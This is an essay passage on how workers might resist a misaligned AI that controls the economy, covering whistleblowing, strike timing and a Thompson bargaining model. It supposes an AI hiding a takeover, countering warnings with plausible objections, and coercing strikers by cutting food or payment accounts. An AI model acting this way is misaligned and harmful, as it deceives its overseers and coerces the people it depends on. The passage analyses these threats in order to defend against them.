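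The people most likely to notice a misaligned AI are researchers inside AI companies, who may be few and easy to contradict. Partly for this reason, Park and Tegmark want more support for whistleblowers. A public warning with documents attached would give workers everywhere the same information at once, but the AI could respond with dozens of plausible objections within 15 minutes.

Workers who wait for clearer evidence can lose the ability to resist. Park and Tegmark describe illustrators who decided in 2022 that the threat from AI art was overblown. A year later, AI art was good enough to take many artists' income, and with it much of their ability to fight back. But acting early means acting on weak evidence. Workers who lose a month's pay over a false alarm will be slower to walk out the next time, and their employer will remind them of the loss. A union could reduce this problem by agreeing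 in advance what would count as proof, although workers might never get that proof if the takeover is hidden.

### Who runs out first

Thompson is more hopeful than most writers about a very powerful AI, partly because it can't steal what people haven't yet made. Strikers still have to eat, and in one version of the model people produce only enough to live on. That leaves nothing worth stealing, so an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. If a trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay as long as it values goods delivered later at 60% or more of goods delivered now. The idea comes from research on communities in west central Africa that lived with the threat of bandits.

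A farming village can threaten to grow only its own food, but city workers buy theirs from shops, and an AI may run the deliveries, payments and electricity those shops depend on. The workers might have food for a week or two, while the AI's chips would last for years. A strike by grid workers could shut down the data centres within days, but it would also cut off their own power. Thompson also treats "the humans" as a single player, so either all of them cut back production or none do. Real households would have to hold out together while the AI offered each of them food.

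The AI's need for workers gives it some reason not to starve them. Thompson argues that even an AI with no rivals would leave people enough to stay productive, because it would also want their output the following year. But this protects workers as a group more than it protects strikers. An AI that needs only nine million of its ten million workers could let the other million go hungry as a warning to the rest. Cutting off food would be openly hostile and therefore risky, so the AI might prefer a less conspicuous penalty, such as disabling the payment accounts of people who miss a shift.

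Strikers who could get food, water and cash from outside the AI-run economy would last longer, and a small group would be much easier to supply than a large one. Neighbours could feed 300 chip technicians for a year. Supplying ten million people would require farms, shops and banks that could already run without the AI. But a company that replaces a warehouse with an automated one has no commercial reason to keep the old one open.
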